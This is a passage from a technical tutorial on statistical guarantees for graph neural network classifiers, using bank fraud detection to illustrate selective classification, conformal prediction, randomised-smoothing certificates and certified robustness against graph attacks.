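To choose the threshold, the algorithm sorts the m held-out nodes by confidence and runs a binary search. It first tries a threshold that answers half of them. If the bound is below r*, the algorithm lowers the threshold to answer more nodes, and otherwise it raises the threshold. The search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up. Each step uses δ divided by the number of steps, so the chance of any bound failing stays below δ.

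Suppose the bank has 1,000 held-out accounts, a target error rate of 10% and δ = 0.10. The search takes ten steps, so each bound uses a failure probability of 0.01. The error counts below are invented.

| Step | Accounts answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 5.3% | answer more |
| 2 | 750 | 45 | 6.0% | 8.3% | answer more |
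| 3 | 875 | 88 | 10.1% | 12.7% | answer fewer |
| 4 | 812 | 64 | 7.9% | 10.4% | answer fewer |
| 10 | 801 | 60 | 7.5% | 9.9% | stop |

The bank can answer about 80% of accounts and state with 90% confidence that at most 9.9% of the answers are wrong. Without a guarantee, it could answer about 87% before the observed error rate reached 10%, so the guarantee reduces coverage by about seven percentage points.

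A low error rate is much harder to guarantee with few labels. With 60 held-out accounts and the same δ, the search takes six steps. Even if the classifier labels all 60 correctly, the bound is 6.6%, so no threshold can guarantee an error rate of 5%. The algorithm returns its last threshold even when the bound is above the target, so the bank has to check the bound before using the threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on images, with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it answered all of them. With about 5,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 1%, the selective classifier answered 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92% among those. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a target of 5%, it answered 44.5%.

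The weak point in their proof is that it treats each threshold as fixed, but every threshold after the first depends on labels the algorithm has already used. The bank can avoid this problem by fixing ten candidate thresholds before looking at the held-out labels, calculating a bound for each with δ/10, and choosing the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target.

### When linked nodes weaken the guarantee

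The theorem assumes that the held-out accounts and the accounts to be labelled are independent draws from one distribution. Linked accounts can violate this assumption because a GNN's errors on them tend to occur together. If the GNN misclassifies one member of a fraud ring, it has probably misclassified the others.

Suppose investigators collect labels in groups of five linked accounts, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.25. This doubles the variance of the observed error rate compared with independent accounts (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2), so the 801 answered accounts provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. With 30 errors among 400 accounts, the bound is 11.1%, which exceeds the target.

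Links between accounts don't invalidate the binomial bound if the bank has a fixed list of accounts to label and draws the held-out accounts from that list at random. Every account on the list already has a true label and a predicted label, so only the draw is random. The number of errors in the sample then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, however the errors cluster in the graph. The binomial bound on the error rate for the whole list is slightly cautious, because draws without replacement vary less than draws with replacement.

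In practice, labels rarely come from a random sample. A bank's investigators, for example, examine accounts that already look suspicious, and the error rate on those accounts may differ from the rate elsewhere. To get a guarantee, the bank therefore has to pay to investigate randomly chosen accounts, most of which will be legitimate.

### Conformal prediction on a graph

Conformal prediction relies on the same kind of random draw. It has three steps:

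1. Give every possible label of every node a conformity score, which measures how well the label fits. The simplest choice is the label's softmax probability.
2. Take the scores of the true labels of n calibration nodes, which are held-out nodes reserved for this purpose. For a permitted miscoverage rate α, set the threshold q to the score ranked α(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded down.
3. For each new node, put every label with a score of at least q into the prediction set.

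Suppose the bank has 19 calibration accounts and sets α to 10%. Since 0.1 × 20 = 2, the threshold q is the second-lowest of the true labels' scores. If the three lowest are 0.12, 0.35 and 0.48, q is 0.35. A new account with probabilities of 0.9 for "fraudulent" and 0.1 for "legitimate" gets the set {fraudulent}. An account with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels.

If the new account is no different from the calibration accounts, its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The set misses the true label only if that score is among the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The share of sets that contain the true label, called the conformal coverage, is therefore at least 90%. Coverage counts every node, including those with several labels in their set, so it does not measure the share of nodes that receive an automatic answer.

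The argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration and test scores is equally likely. In *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that this holds even when a GNN trains on the features and links of the test nodes, provided the graph is fixed and a random draw separates calibration nodes from test nodes. Training uses the calibration nodes in the same way and uses neither group's labels, so each node's score is the same whichever group it ends up in. The calibration scores are therefore a simple random sample from a fixed list of scores.

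The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so results with a single sample can be worse. With a 95% target and a large test set, the standard deviation of conformal coverage is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 calibration nodes and 2.1 points for 100. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) describes 1,000 calibration nodes as unrealistic and uses 100 to 150.

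Exchangeability can fail when a graph grows. In a payment network, for example, the calibration accounts are older than the new ones, which differ systematically because they have had little time to form links. Payments by new accounts also change the neighbourhoods of older accounts, so stored calibration scores become outdated. *Similarity-Navigated Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) limits its method to fixed graphs for this reason. For new nodes, it refers readers to NAPS, a 2023 method by Jase Clarkson that adapts conformal prediction to data that are not exchangeable.

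Calibrating the softmax probabilities does not replace the conformal step. Huang and colleagues built sets by adding labels in order of calibrated probability until their combined probability exceeded 95%. On PubMed, the sets from all five calibration methods contained the true label only about 90% of the time.

Conformal prediction can have valid coverage overall but much lower coverage for some groups of nodes. On the Cora citation network, standard conformal prediction had 95% coverage overall. When Huang and colleagues grouped nodes by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is, coverage in the worst group was only 78%. The bank's busiest accounts could likewise have much less reliable prediction sets than average.

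### Making the sets smaller

A set of all the labels always contains the true one, so a useful method also has to keep the sets small. Most work on graphs starts with adaptive prediction sets (APS), which score a label by adding up the probabilities of all labels from the most likely down to that one. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. A low score means a good fit, so the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

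CF-GNN, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds a second GNN that takes the first network's class probabilities as input and adjusts each node's probabilities using those of its neighbours. During training, it runs a simulated conformal step on part of the calibration data and minimises a smooth approximation of the average prediction set size. It then uses the remaining calibration nodes to set the real threshold. At 95% conformal coverage, CF-GNN reduced the average set size from 3.80 labels to 1.76 on Cora and from 1.60 to 1.29 on PubMed.

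On CiteSeer, the average set size fell from 3.86 to 0.99. An average of 0.99 means that at least 1% of the sets are empty, and a system that answers only when a set contains exactly one label has to abstain on those nodes too.

SNAPS, the method of Song and colleagues, needs no second network. It replaces the score s(v, y) of label y for node v with a weighted average:

The combined score for node v and label y is (1 − λ − μ) · s(v, y) + λ · (average score of y among nodes with similar features) + μ · (average score of y among neighbours).

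The first of these averages gives more weight to more similar nodes. Suppose an account's own softmax score for "legitimate" is 0.40, but the average score is 0.10 among similar accounts and 0.10 among neighbours. With λ = μ = 1/3, the new score is 0.20. If the recalculated threshold is still 0.35, "legitimate" is removed from the set, which leaves one label.

Song and colleagues report the average set size and the singleton hit ratio, which is the share of all nodes whose set contains the true label and nothing else. These are their results with a GCN at 95% conformal coverage:

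| Dataset | Set size: APS | Set size: SNAPS | Singleton hits: APS | Singleton hits: SNAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1.28 | 1.04 | 76.7% | 91.2% |
| Photo | 1.89 | 1.31 | 54.3% | 78.5% |
| CoraML | 2.42 | 1.68 | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| PubMed | 1.79 | 1.62 | 33.7% | 43.0% |
| Arxiv | 4.30 | 3.62 | 22.6% | 23.5% |
| Products | 14.92 | 7.68 | 15.5% | 22.4% |
| CoraFull | 17.54 | 9.80 | 10.2% | 5.8% |

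A method can produce smaller sets on average and still give fewer correct single labels. On CoraFull, SNAPS almost halved the average set size but also almost halved the singleton hit ratio. On CoraML, RAPS, a variant of APS, averaged 2.21 labels per set, fewer than APS, but its singleton hit ratio was 22.2%, half that of APS. A bank that answers only when the set contains a single label should choose a method by its singleton hit ratio rather than its average set size.

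CF-GNN's large percentage reductions in prediction set size may also partly reflect a weak baseline. On CS, a network of computer scientists linked by joint papers, Huang and colleagues' APS baseline averaged 7.79 labels per set, which CF-GNN reduced to 2.95. Song and colleagues' APS baseline averaged 1.91 on the same network, although they trained on fewer labels. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues' version counts only a random fraction of the candidate label's own probability, which avoids unnecessarily high coverage.

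### Answering only when the set has one label

A simple way to turn prediction sets into a selective classifier is to answer when the set has one label and abstain otherwise, much as one of Kuchipudi and colleagues' baselines did. With this rule, more than 10% of the answers can be wrong even when the miscoverage rate is 10%.

Let α be the miscoverage rate, s the share of nodes with a single label in their set, and e the error rate among those nodes. Wrong singletons make up a share e·s of all nodes. Each one is a set that misses the true label, so they cannot outnumber all the misses:

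e · s ≤ α, and therefore e ≤ α / s.

If at most 10% of prediction sets miss the true label and 60% of sets contain a single label, the error rate among answered nodes is at most 0.10/0.60, or 16.7%. Among 1,000 accounts, up to 100 sets miss the true label, and all 100 may belong to the 600 answered accounts.

This worst case occurs for the bank. With two classes, a set of two labels always contains the true one, so unless some sets are empty, every miss is a wrong singleton and the error rate among answered accounts is exactly α/s. With more classes, larger sets can also miss the true label, so the error rate can be lower.

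The miscoverage rate also varies with the calibration sample. With 100 calibration nodes and a target of 10%, its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a rate of 13% would not be unusual. If 60% of nodes receive singleton prediction sets, the bound on the error rate among those nodes would then be 21.7%.

The results for SNAPS show how much the share of singletons matters. The singleton hit ratio h leaves out wrong singletons, so the true share of singletons lies between h and h + α. The error rate among them is at most α/(h + α), which for α = 5% gives:

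| Dataset | Share of nodes answered | Error rate among them, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 91% to 96% | 5.2% |
| Photo | 79% to 84% | 6.0% |
| CoraML | 56% to 61% | 8.2% |
| PubMed | 43% to 48% | 10.4% |
| Arxiv | 24% to 29% | 17.5% |
| Products | 22% to 27% | 18.3% |
| CoraFull | 6% to 11% | 46.5% |

A 5% miscoverage rate approximates the error rate among answered nodes on Physics, but on CoraFull almost half of the answers could be wrong at the same miscoverage rate.

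To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% among singletons, the bank needs α ≤ 0.10 × s. Lowering α enlarges the sets and usually reduces s, so both sides of the inequality usually fall. For instance, an α of 6% might leave 50% singletons and bound their error rate at 12%, while an α of 4% might leave 40% singletons and lower the bound to 10%. If the bank tries several values of α, it should check the chosen one on a fresh sample of labels.

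With two classes, selection with guaranteed risk is a simpler option than the singleton rule. If softmax probability is the conformity score and q is below one half, a set has one label exactly when the less likely label scores below q, which means that confidence is above 1 − q. With q = 0.35, the bank answers for accounts with confidence above 0.65. The singleton rule is then a confidence threshold, but the bank has not calibrated it for the error rate among answers. Selection with guaranteed risk ranks accounts the same way and controls that error rate directly.

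### Prediction sets that allow for attacks

These guarantees assume that nobody has manipulated the graph. *EvA* reports that an attacker who changes a small share of the links can break ordinary conformal coverage. Zargarbashi and colleagues restore the guarantee by enlarging the sets. For each label, they compute an upper bound on the conformity score over every input within the attack budget, and include the label if the bound reaches q. To get this bound, they average scores over many randomly altered copies of the input and calculate a limit on how far an attack can move the average.

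If the observed input is within the attacker's budget of the clean one, the upper bound covers the clean input. Every label in the clean set has a clean score of at least q, so its upper bound is also at least q and the label appears in the enlarged set. The enlarged set therefore contains the clean set and is at least as likely to include the true label. When additions and deletions have separate budgets, the defender has to swap them, because undoing an addition requires a deletion.

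Suppose an attacker can raise any label's score by at most 0.2. An account with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 keeps its single label, since 0.1 + 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.35. An account with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 now gets both labels. An account now needs a top score above 0.85 to get a single label, up from 0.65.

If this reduces the share of singletons from 60% to 35%, the provable bound on their error rate rises from 16.7% to 28.6%. The guarantee under attack still allows 10% miscoverage, and all of those errors may be among the singletons, which are now fewer. On an unattacked graph, the actual error rate may well fall, because larger sets miss the true label less often.

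An enlarged set with only one label gives extra protection. It contains the clean set, so the clean set must have held either that same label or nothing. An attacker within the budget therefore cannot have replaced a different single label with the one the bank sees.

The method handles changes to test inputs and to the features or labels of a limited number of calibration points. It can also handle attacks on test and calibration data together, but the sets then become even larger. Poisoned training data may enlarge the sets but do not break conformal coverage, because the guarantee holds even for a bad model. In tests on CIFAR-10 images, flipping one calibration label reduced ordinary conformal coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%. The robust version kept coverage at 90.0%, and the average set grew from 1.41 to 1.58 labels.

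Protecting against changed features can enlarge the prediction sets much more. When Zargarbashi and colleagues allowed for changes to every calibration image at the larger of two attack sizes, the sets contained an average of 7.32 of the ten labels. At most 30% of the sets can have had a single label, because a larger share would bring the average below 7.32 even if every other set contained all ten.

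Their only graph experiment used Cora-ML with random changes to node features and did not test protection against changed links. The enlarged sets were smaller than those of an earlier robust method at every attack size. Through message passing, changes to one account can also alter the scores of nearby test and calibration accounts, so a guarantee for a whole graph has to cover these indirect effects.

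The guarantee also covers only attacks meant to make the sets miss the true label. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an attacker may instead try to make the sets larger, which would force a bank that answers only when a set contains a single label to abstain more often.

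## Certifying nodes by random votes, and abstaining when the vote is close

Zargarbashi and colleagues averaged scores over many randomly altered inputs to limit how far an attack could move the scores. Randomised smoothing applies the same idea to the label. A base classifier, which can be any GNN, votes on a label for each altered copy of the input, and the smoothed classifier returns the majority choice. Randomisation hides or undoes the attacker's changes in some copies, so a small attack can move only a limited share of the vote and cannot overturn a large lead.

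### From votes to a label

With the sample sizes that Scholten and colleagues used, labelling and certifying the nodes takes five steps:

1. Make 1,000 altered copies of the graph, classify them, and pick the label with the most votes for each node.
2. Make 3,000 new copies and count the votes again.
3. Compute a lower bound on the leading label's true share, and an upper bound on the share of every other label.
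4. Abstain if the leader's lower bound is not above the runner-up's upper bound.
5. Otherwise, return the leading label and compute its certified radius.

The leading label needs its own sample because a label picked for doing well in one sample tends to look stronger there than it really is.

Step 3 uses Clopper-Pearson bounds, which come from the same binomial formula as Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound on the error rate. If k of n copies vote for a label, the lower bound is the share p that solves

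Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) = a.

At any smaller share, the probability of k or more votes would be below a. The upper bound comes in the same way from the probability of k or fewer votes.

The user chooses α, the permitted probability that at least one of a node's bounds is wrong. Bojchevski and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally among the C classes, so a = α/C for each bound. All of a node's bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, any returned label is the true winner, the label that would win a count of all possible copies. Statistical abstention therefore keeps the probability of returning any other label to at most α.

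### Deleting and adding links at different rates

The simplest way to alter a graph is to flip every entry in its table of links with the same probability, so that existing links vanish and missing ones appear at the same rate. This fails because real graphs are sparse. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, so almost every entry is a missing link. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a flip rate of 0.01 adds about 28 random links per paper, while the average paper has six real ones. A much lower rate would preserve the graph but rarely undo an attacker's change, so it would certify very little.

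Sparsity-aware smoothing uses two rates, p₋ for deleting a link and p₊ for adding one. In one test, p₋ was 0.4 and p₊ was 0.00002. On Cora-ML, this deletes about 3,200 links per copy and adds about 80. The same method works for features, since each paper uses only a few of the 2,879 words in the vocabulary. With a single flip rate of 0.1, the certified radius averaged about two changed words per paper. With p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0.01, it averaged 12.7 deleted words or 4.9 added ones.

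To find the radius, the method assumes the least robust classifier that could have produced the observed vote. The calculation is simplest when the copies only lose links. Suppose p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0, and the leader's true share is at least p.

If the attacker adds r links, a copy of the attacked graph loses all of them with probability 0.6^r. Such copies look exactly like copies of the clean graph. In the worst case, the leader gets no votes from the remaining copies, so its share falls to p · 0.6^r.

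If the attacker deletes r links, every copy of the attacked graph lacks them, but a copy of the clean graph lacks them all with probability 0.6^r. In the worst case, all the votes against the leader came from the clean-graph copies that lack all r links. The leader's share on the attacked graph is then 1 − (1 − p)/0.6^r.

The label is safe if the remaining share is above one half. With p = 0.95, the share is 0.57 after one added link and 0.34 after two, so the certified radius is one addition. For deletions, the share is 0.61 after four links and 0.36 after five, so the radius is four deletions.

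A fraudster can add links simply by making payments, so a radius of one addition seems small. If those payments are already in the observed graph, however, the deletion radius is the relevant one, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out. The fraudster could then have added up to four of the observed links without changing the label.

When copies can both lose and gain links, the method groups them by how many of the attacked entries the noise has flipped. It then assigns the leading class's votes first to the groups most typical of the clean graph, the least favourable assignment. An attack with r changes gives only r + 1 groups, so the time this step takes does not depend on the size of the graph. Certifying all the test papers in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, most of it spent classifying a million copies.

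### Intercepting an attacker's messages

Sparsity-aware smoothing counts every changed feature separately, so it offers little protection against someone who controls an account and can rewrite its whole record. It also treats the GNN as a black box, whereas Scholten and colleagues use the GNN's message passing to get a stronger guarantee against such attackers.

In each copy, their method deletes each link with probability p_d and masks each node with probability p_a, replacing all of a masked node's features with a placeholder. An attacker's features can affect the target only if the attacker's node is unmasked and an unbroken path leads from it to the target.

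Let E be the event that at least one message from an attacked node reaches the target, and let Δ be its probability. For any label y,

share of y = P(y wins the copy and E happens) + P(y wins the copy and E does not happen).

If E does not happen, the GNN computes the target's label from the same information before and after the attack, which leaves the second term unchanged. The first term is always between 0 and Δ, so an attack can change the share of y by at most Δ.

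In the worst case, every copy in which E happened switches from the leader to the runner-up. The leader loses Δ and the runner-up gains Δ, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 2Δ.

It remains to calculate Δ. The target always receives its own features unless the noise masks them, so Δ = 1 − p_a if the attacker controls the target itself. For another node w,

Δ_w = (1 − p_a) · [ 1 − Π (1 − (1 − p_d)^|q|) ],

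where the product runs over all paths q from w to the target with no more links than the GNN has layers, and |q| is the number of links in the path. If the attacker controls several nodes, the formula is

Δ = 1 − (1 − Δ_1)(1 − Δ_2) … (1 − Δ_ρ),

using the ρ nodes with the largest individual values. Both formulas treat paths as independent. When paths share links, the true Δ is smaller, so the error is on the safe side.

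With p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, a two-layer GNN gives these values when each attacked account has only one path to the target:

| Accounts the attacker controls | Δ | Lead needed (2Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| the target itself | 0.206 | 41.2 points |
| one neighbour | 0.142 | 28.4 points |
| one account two links away | 0.098 | 19.6 points |
| two accounts two links away | 0.187 | 37.3 points |
| two neighbours | 0.264 | 52.8 points |
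| the target and one neighbour | 0.319 | 63.8 points |

Extra paths increase these values. If a neighbour also shares one other contact with the target, its Δ rises from 0.142 to 0.173. Δ can never exceed 0.206, because the noise still masks the neighbour in 79.4% of copies. A lead of more than 41.2 points therefore protects against changes to any single account.

Fewer links mean fewer paths and a smaller Δ. Scholten and colleagues removed weak links from Cora-ML, which reduced its directed links from 15,962 to 14,606. They could then certify considerably more predictions against attacks from two links away, and accuracy stayed at 80%. The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot influence which links the defender removes.

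The method assumes the attacker cannot add links, since each new link could create more paths to the target. A bank whose customers can pay anyone would need a separate certificate for links, such as the sparsity-aware one.

### Three accounts

Suppose the bank uses the three labels "legitimate", "fraudulent" and "mule" (an account that passes on stolen money for someone else). It classifies 3,000 copies with the noise levels above and sets α to 0.01, so each bound may fail with probability 0.01/3. The vote counts for accounts A, B and C are invented, and the bounds are exact Clopper-Pearson bounds.

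| Account | Leader's votes | Runner-up's votes | Leader's share, at least | Runner-up's share, at most | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 (70%) | 600 (20%) | 67.7% | 22.1% | 45.6 points |
| B | 1,500 (50%) | 900 (30%) | 47.5% | 32.3% | 15.2 points |
| C | 1,380 (46%) | 1,320 (44%) | 43.5% | 46.5% | none |

Account A gets a label and a certificate against changes to any one account, because its lead of 45.6 points is more than the required 41.2. It has no certificate against changes to two neighbours, which requires a lead of 52.8 points. Its label is safe if the attacker controls two accounts that are each two links away, since that requires a lead of only 37.3 points.

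If the other 30% of A's votes had all gone to one label instead of being split between two, the lead would have been at most about 40 points, and A would have had no certificate against changes to its own record. With only two labels, the leading label's true share must be above 70.6% for that certificate.

Account B gets a label because its bounds don't overlap. But it has no certificate, since a certificate against even one altered account two links away requires a lead of 19.6 points. The bounds for account C overlap, so the smoothed classifier abstains.

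A certificate guarantees only that the true winner stays the same after an attack. The bank may still get no answer, because the attacker may be able to shrink the winner's lead until the sampled bounds overlap. If the true shares for A are 70% and 20%, changing one account can reduce the lead from 50 points to about 9, which would usually still be enough to decide a vote of 3,000 copies. For an account whose lead is only just above 41.2 points, the attack could leave almost no lead and cause the classifier to abstain.

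### What more copies can and cannot change

Like account Q, account C could get a label from more copies, but not a certificate. If its split stayed at 46 to 44, about 18,500 copies would separate the bounds.

If Account B's true shares are 50% and 30%, its lead of 20 points is just above the 19.6 needed for a certificate against one account two links away. Proving this would take about 460,000 copies. No number of copies can certify Account A against changes to two neighbours, because its true lead of 50 points is less than the required 52.8.

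The bank should fix the number of copies in advance. If it keeps adding copies until the bounds separate, each check is another chance for a false winner, and the error probability can exceed α. To check the vote several times, it can divide α among the checks.

No lead can exceed 100 points, so message interception cannot certify any node when Δ is 0.5 or more. If the method only masks features, Δ is 1 − p_a^ρ for ρ attacked nodes. Certifying a label against one attacked node then requires a masking rate above 0.5, against two above 0.707, and against ten above 0.933. Deleting links as well raises the maximum number of attackers a certificate can cover when they are further away. At the noise levels used for A, B and C, and with one path per attacker, the method could at best certify a label against four altered neighbours or six altered accounts two links away.

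This limit explains why large samples help so little. On Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues' certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 copies, which took 17 seconds. Sparsity-aware smoothing benefits more from large samples. In the example where copies only lose links, a unanimous vote of 3,000 copies certifies 11 deletions, and a unanimous vote of a million certifies 22.

A higher masking rate raises the limit but leaves the GNN with less information. At 0.794, each copy hides the features of about four accounts in five, often including the account being classified. Scholten and colleagues reduced this loss with a skip-connection, which runs each node's unmasked features through the GNN without any links and adds the result to the output. Their Cora-ML test with p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794 used a skip-connection and had an accuracy of 79%. However, the skip-connection removes the guarantee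 against changes to the target's own features, so the value of 0.206 for the target applies only without it. A skip-connection would therefore be a poor choice for a bank, since fraudsters can usually change their own behaviour.

### False certificates across a whole graph

The 1% error probability applies to each node separately. If the bank tests 1,000 accounts at α = 0.01, it should expect up to ten of them to have at least one wrong bound, and so up to ten false certificates. The number of false certificates will often be lower, because a slightly wrong bound doesn't make a certificate false when the lead is large.

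The false certificates could make up a larger share of the certificates the bank issues. If only 200 of the 1,000 accounts get one, ten false certificates would be 5% of those issued. The errors may also occur together. Each run of the GNN labels every node in a copy of the graph, so the bank will normally use the same 3,000 copies for every account, and an unusual sample can affect many linked accounts at once.

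The Bonferroni correction described above covers the classes of one node. The bank can extend it to all 1,000 accounts by setting α to 0.00001 for each. There would then be at least a 99% chance that none of its certificates is false, however closely the errors are related. Account A's guaranteed lead falls only from 45.6 to 42.7 points, which is still enough to certify it against one altered account. Scholten and colleagues likewise found almost no difference in certified predictions between α = 0.05 and α = 0.0001 with 2,000 copies.

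### Adding noise to only some of the nodes

Masking protects against any change to a node's features, but it also removes all the information in them. Adding noise to every node's features keeps more information but protects only against a limited number of changed entries. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. It selects each node with a fixed probability s and adds noise only to the features of the selected nodes. This is suited to defending against an attacker who controls a few nodes and can make many, but not unlimited, changes to each.

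If the attacker controls r nodes, the noise misses at least one of them with probability Δ = 1 − s^r. The certificate treats all of those copies as lost. For the rest, it uses an existing certificate for the noise, in three steps:

1. Subtract Δ from the leader's share and divide by 1 − Δ. This gives the leader's worst-case share among copies in which every attacked node has noise.
2. Apply the existing certificate to this share.
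3. Multiply the result by 1 − Δ and check that it is above one half.

Suppose s = 0.81, the attacker controls one account, and the leader's share is 0.90. Then Δ is 0.19, and step 1 gives (0.90 − 0.19)/0.81 = 0.877. If the noise deletes each feature of a selected account with probability 0.6 and adds none, the earlier formula for deletions applies. After two deleted features the share is 0.657, and multiplying by 0.81 gives 0.532, so the label is safe. After three, the product is 0.347, which is too low.

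If the method had masked the selected accounts and the leading label had still kept a 0.90 share of the votes, the condition would have been 0.90 − 0.19 > 0.5, and the label would have been safe against any change to one account. But masking usually reduces the leading label's share. If the share fell to 0.65, the difference would be 0.46, which is below 0.5, and there would be no certificate. Hierarchical smoothing is therefore useful when noise preserves a clear majority and masking does not.

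The method also adds a column to the data that marks which nodes the noise selected. Without this column, an unselected node could look the same as a selected node that the noise left unchanged, and the simple division into two kinds of copies would no longer work.

Scholten and colleagues tested the method on Cora-ML against an attacker who could delete up to 40 words from one paper, where the average paper has about 51. Hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than either masking or noise across the whole graph. One of the best settings used a selection probability of 0.81.

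### Repairing copies and filtering votes

Noise strong enough to certify predictions against added links can ruin the graph, even with separate rates for adding and deleting links. A p₊ of 0.1 adds about 395,000 links to a network the size of Cora-ML. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu et al., 2026) keeps the strong noise but repairs each noisy copy before the GNN classifies it, then discards low-confidence votes.

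The repair step compares node features to remove unlikely links and add likely ones. The simplest version measures how many features two nodes have in common, and two others learn from data which nodes tend to be linked. On the CiteSeer citation network, with enough noise to allow for 20 added links, one of the learned versions raised ordinary accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9%. Guessing at random among the six classes would give 16.7%.

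A sparsity-aware certificate still holds with the repair because it places no conditions on the classifier, so the repair step and the GNN together count as a new base classifier. But message interception depends on the paths in each copy, and added links would create new paths. The repair also relies on features, so the argument assumes that the attacker changes only links.

Conditional smoothing, the other part of AuditVotes, filters out a copy's vote on a node if the GNN's confidence in the node's label is too low. The filter needs only one comparison per vote. Lai and colleagues prove that certificates remain possible with any filter, but the calculation has to allow for an attacker who changes which votes pass.

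In message interception, for example, a discarded copy can count as a vote for an extra option, "no vote". If no message from the attacker reaches the target, the GNN's label and confidence stay the same, so the attack can still change each option's share by at most Δ. The label is safe if its lead is more than 2Δ, with shares measured as fractions of all copies, including discarded ones.

Suppose the filter keeps 1,200 of account B's 3,000 votes, of which 960 are for the leader and 180 for the runner-up. The lead is 65 points as a share of the remaining votes, but 26 points as a share of all 3,000 copies, up from 20 before filtering. With the same α, the guaranteed lead rises from 15.2 to 22.4 points. Account B now has a certificate against one altered account two links away, which requires a guaranteed lead of 19.6 points, but still has none against an altered neighbour.

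In this example, filtering helps because the discarded votes favoured the runner-up by 720 to 540. If they had favoured the leader, removing them would have reduced the lead as a share of all copies.

The filter also makes the vote depend on the GNN's confidence. Account P earlier had an almost unanimous vote and a certificate, although the GNN's confidence was only 0.55. A threshold of 0.8 would discard nearly all of those votes, and the few left would rarely be enough to separate the bounds or support a certificate.

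## Certifying nodes without sampling: robust, vulnerable or undecided

Random votes certify only the smoothed classifier. A bank that wants to keep its ordinary GNN can instead analyse the trained network's weights, which involves no sampling error. This analysis can also prove that a node is vulnerable by finding an attack that changes its label.

Zügner and Günnemann published the first such method for GNNs in 2019. It covers changes to binary features in a GCN, within the total budget Q and the per-node budget q described earlier.

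### Bounding the worst-case margin

The worst-case margin is hard to compute because there are too many attacks to try one by one. The network also contains ReLU functions, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, and the kink at 0 rules out the fast methods that solve purely linear problems. The method therefore relaxes the network, which means it allows each ReLU a range of outputs with straight edges:

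1. For each hidden unit, calculate the lowest value R and the highest value S that its input u can take under any permitted attack. In the first hidden layer, S is the unattacked input plus the Q largest increases that single features can cause, with at most q from any one node. R works the same way with decreases.
2. If R and S have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no relaxation. If R is negative and S is positive, allow any output that is at least 0, at least u, and at most S(u − R)/(S − R).
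3. Find the lowest margin over all permitted attacks and all permitted outputs.

Step 3 includes everything the real network could do under attack, so its result is never higher than the true worst-case margin. If the result is positive against every other class, the node is robust. The calculation also lets the attacker change a feature by a fraction, but Zügner and Günnemann prove that this doesn't affect the result, because at least one of the worst attacks changes only whole features.

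Suppose an account's margin is m − ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₂), and both inputs are 0 before any attack. One feature can raise u₁ by 1, another can lower it by 1, and two more features do the same to u₂. The attacker may change one feature. Then R = −1 and S = 1 for both units, so each output is at most (u + 1)/2 and their sum is at most 1 + (u₁ + u₂)/2. A single change can raise u₁ + u₂ by at most 1, so the sum of the outputs is at most 1.5 and the margin is at least m − 1.5.

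This proof multiplies the constraints by suitable weights and adds them up. Solving the dual problem does the same for networks of any size, by searching for the weights that give the best bound. Any permitted weights give a valid bound, even if a poor one, whereas a search for the worst attack proves nothing if it stops early, because it may have missed a worse one. Zügner and Günnemann therefore supply default weights that need no search. With these, bounding a node takes about as much computation as running the GNN on its receptive field once per class.

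### Three verdicts

The dual solution also ranks the features by how much a change to each would lower the bound. The method changes the highest-ranked features within the budget and runs the real GNN on the result. In the example, the attack raises u₁ to 1 and leaves u₂ at 0. The real outputs are 1 and 0, so the real margin is m − 1. The relaxed network gave a lower figure because it allowed the second unit an output of 0.5. For three accounts with different values of m, the results are:

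| Account | Margin before attack | Lower bound | Real margin after the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | robust |
| E | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | undecided |
| F | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 | vulnerable |

Accounts E and F both lack a certificate, but they need different handling. No proof can certify F at this budget, because the bank already has an attack that works. The attack changes particular features, so an investigator can check whether those entries are genuine, and the bank can make them harder to falsify. Account E is in fact safe, because no single change brings its margin below 0.2. An investigator would have no suspicious entry to look for, so the bank should try more computation first.

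The bank can repeat the test with different budgets. If an account is robust to 8 changed features but an attack that changes 12 succeeds, the largest budget it can withstand is between 8 and 11.

The verdicts also give lower and upper limits on the share of robust nodes in the whole graph. If 550 of 1,000 accounts are robust, 250 are vulnerable and 200 are undecided, the true share of robust accounts is between 55% and 75%. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) measure the gap between these limits over a range of budgets and call it the uncertainty region. Their method bounds each hidden value with formulas in the input features instead of fixed numbers, and they report a smaller gap and faster computation than earlier methods.

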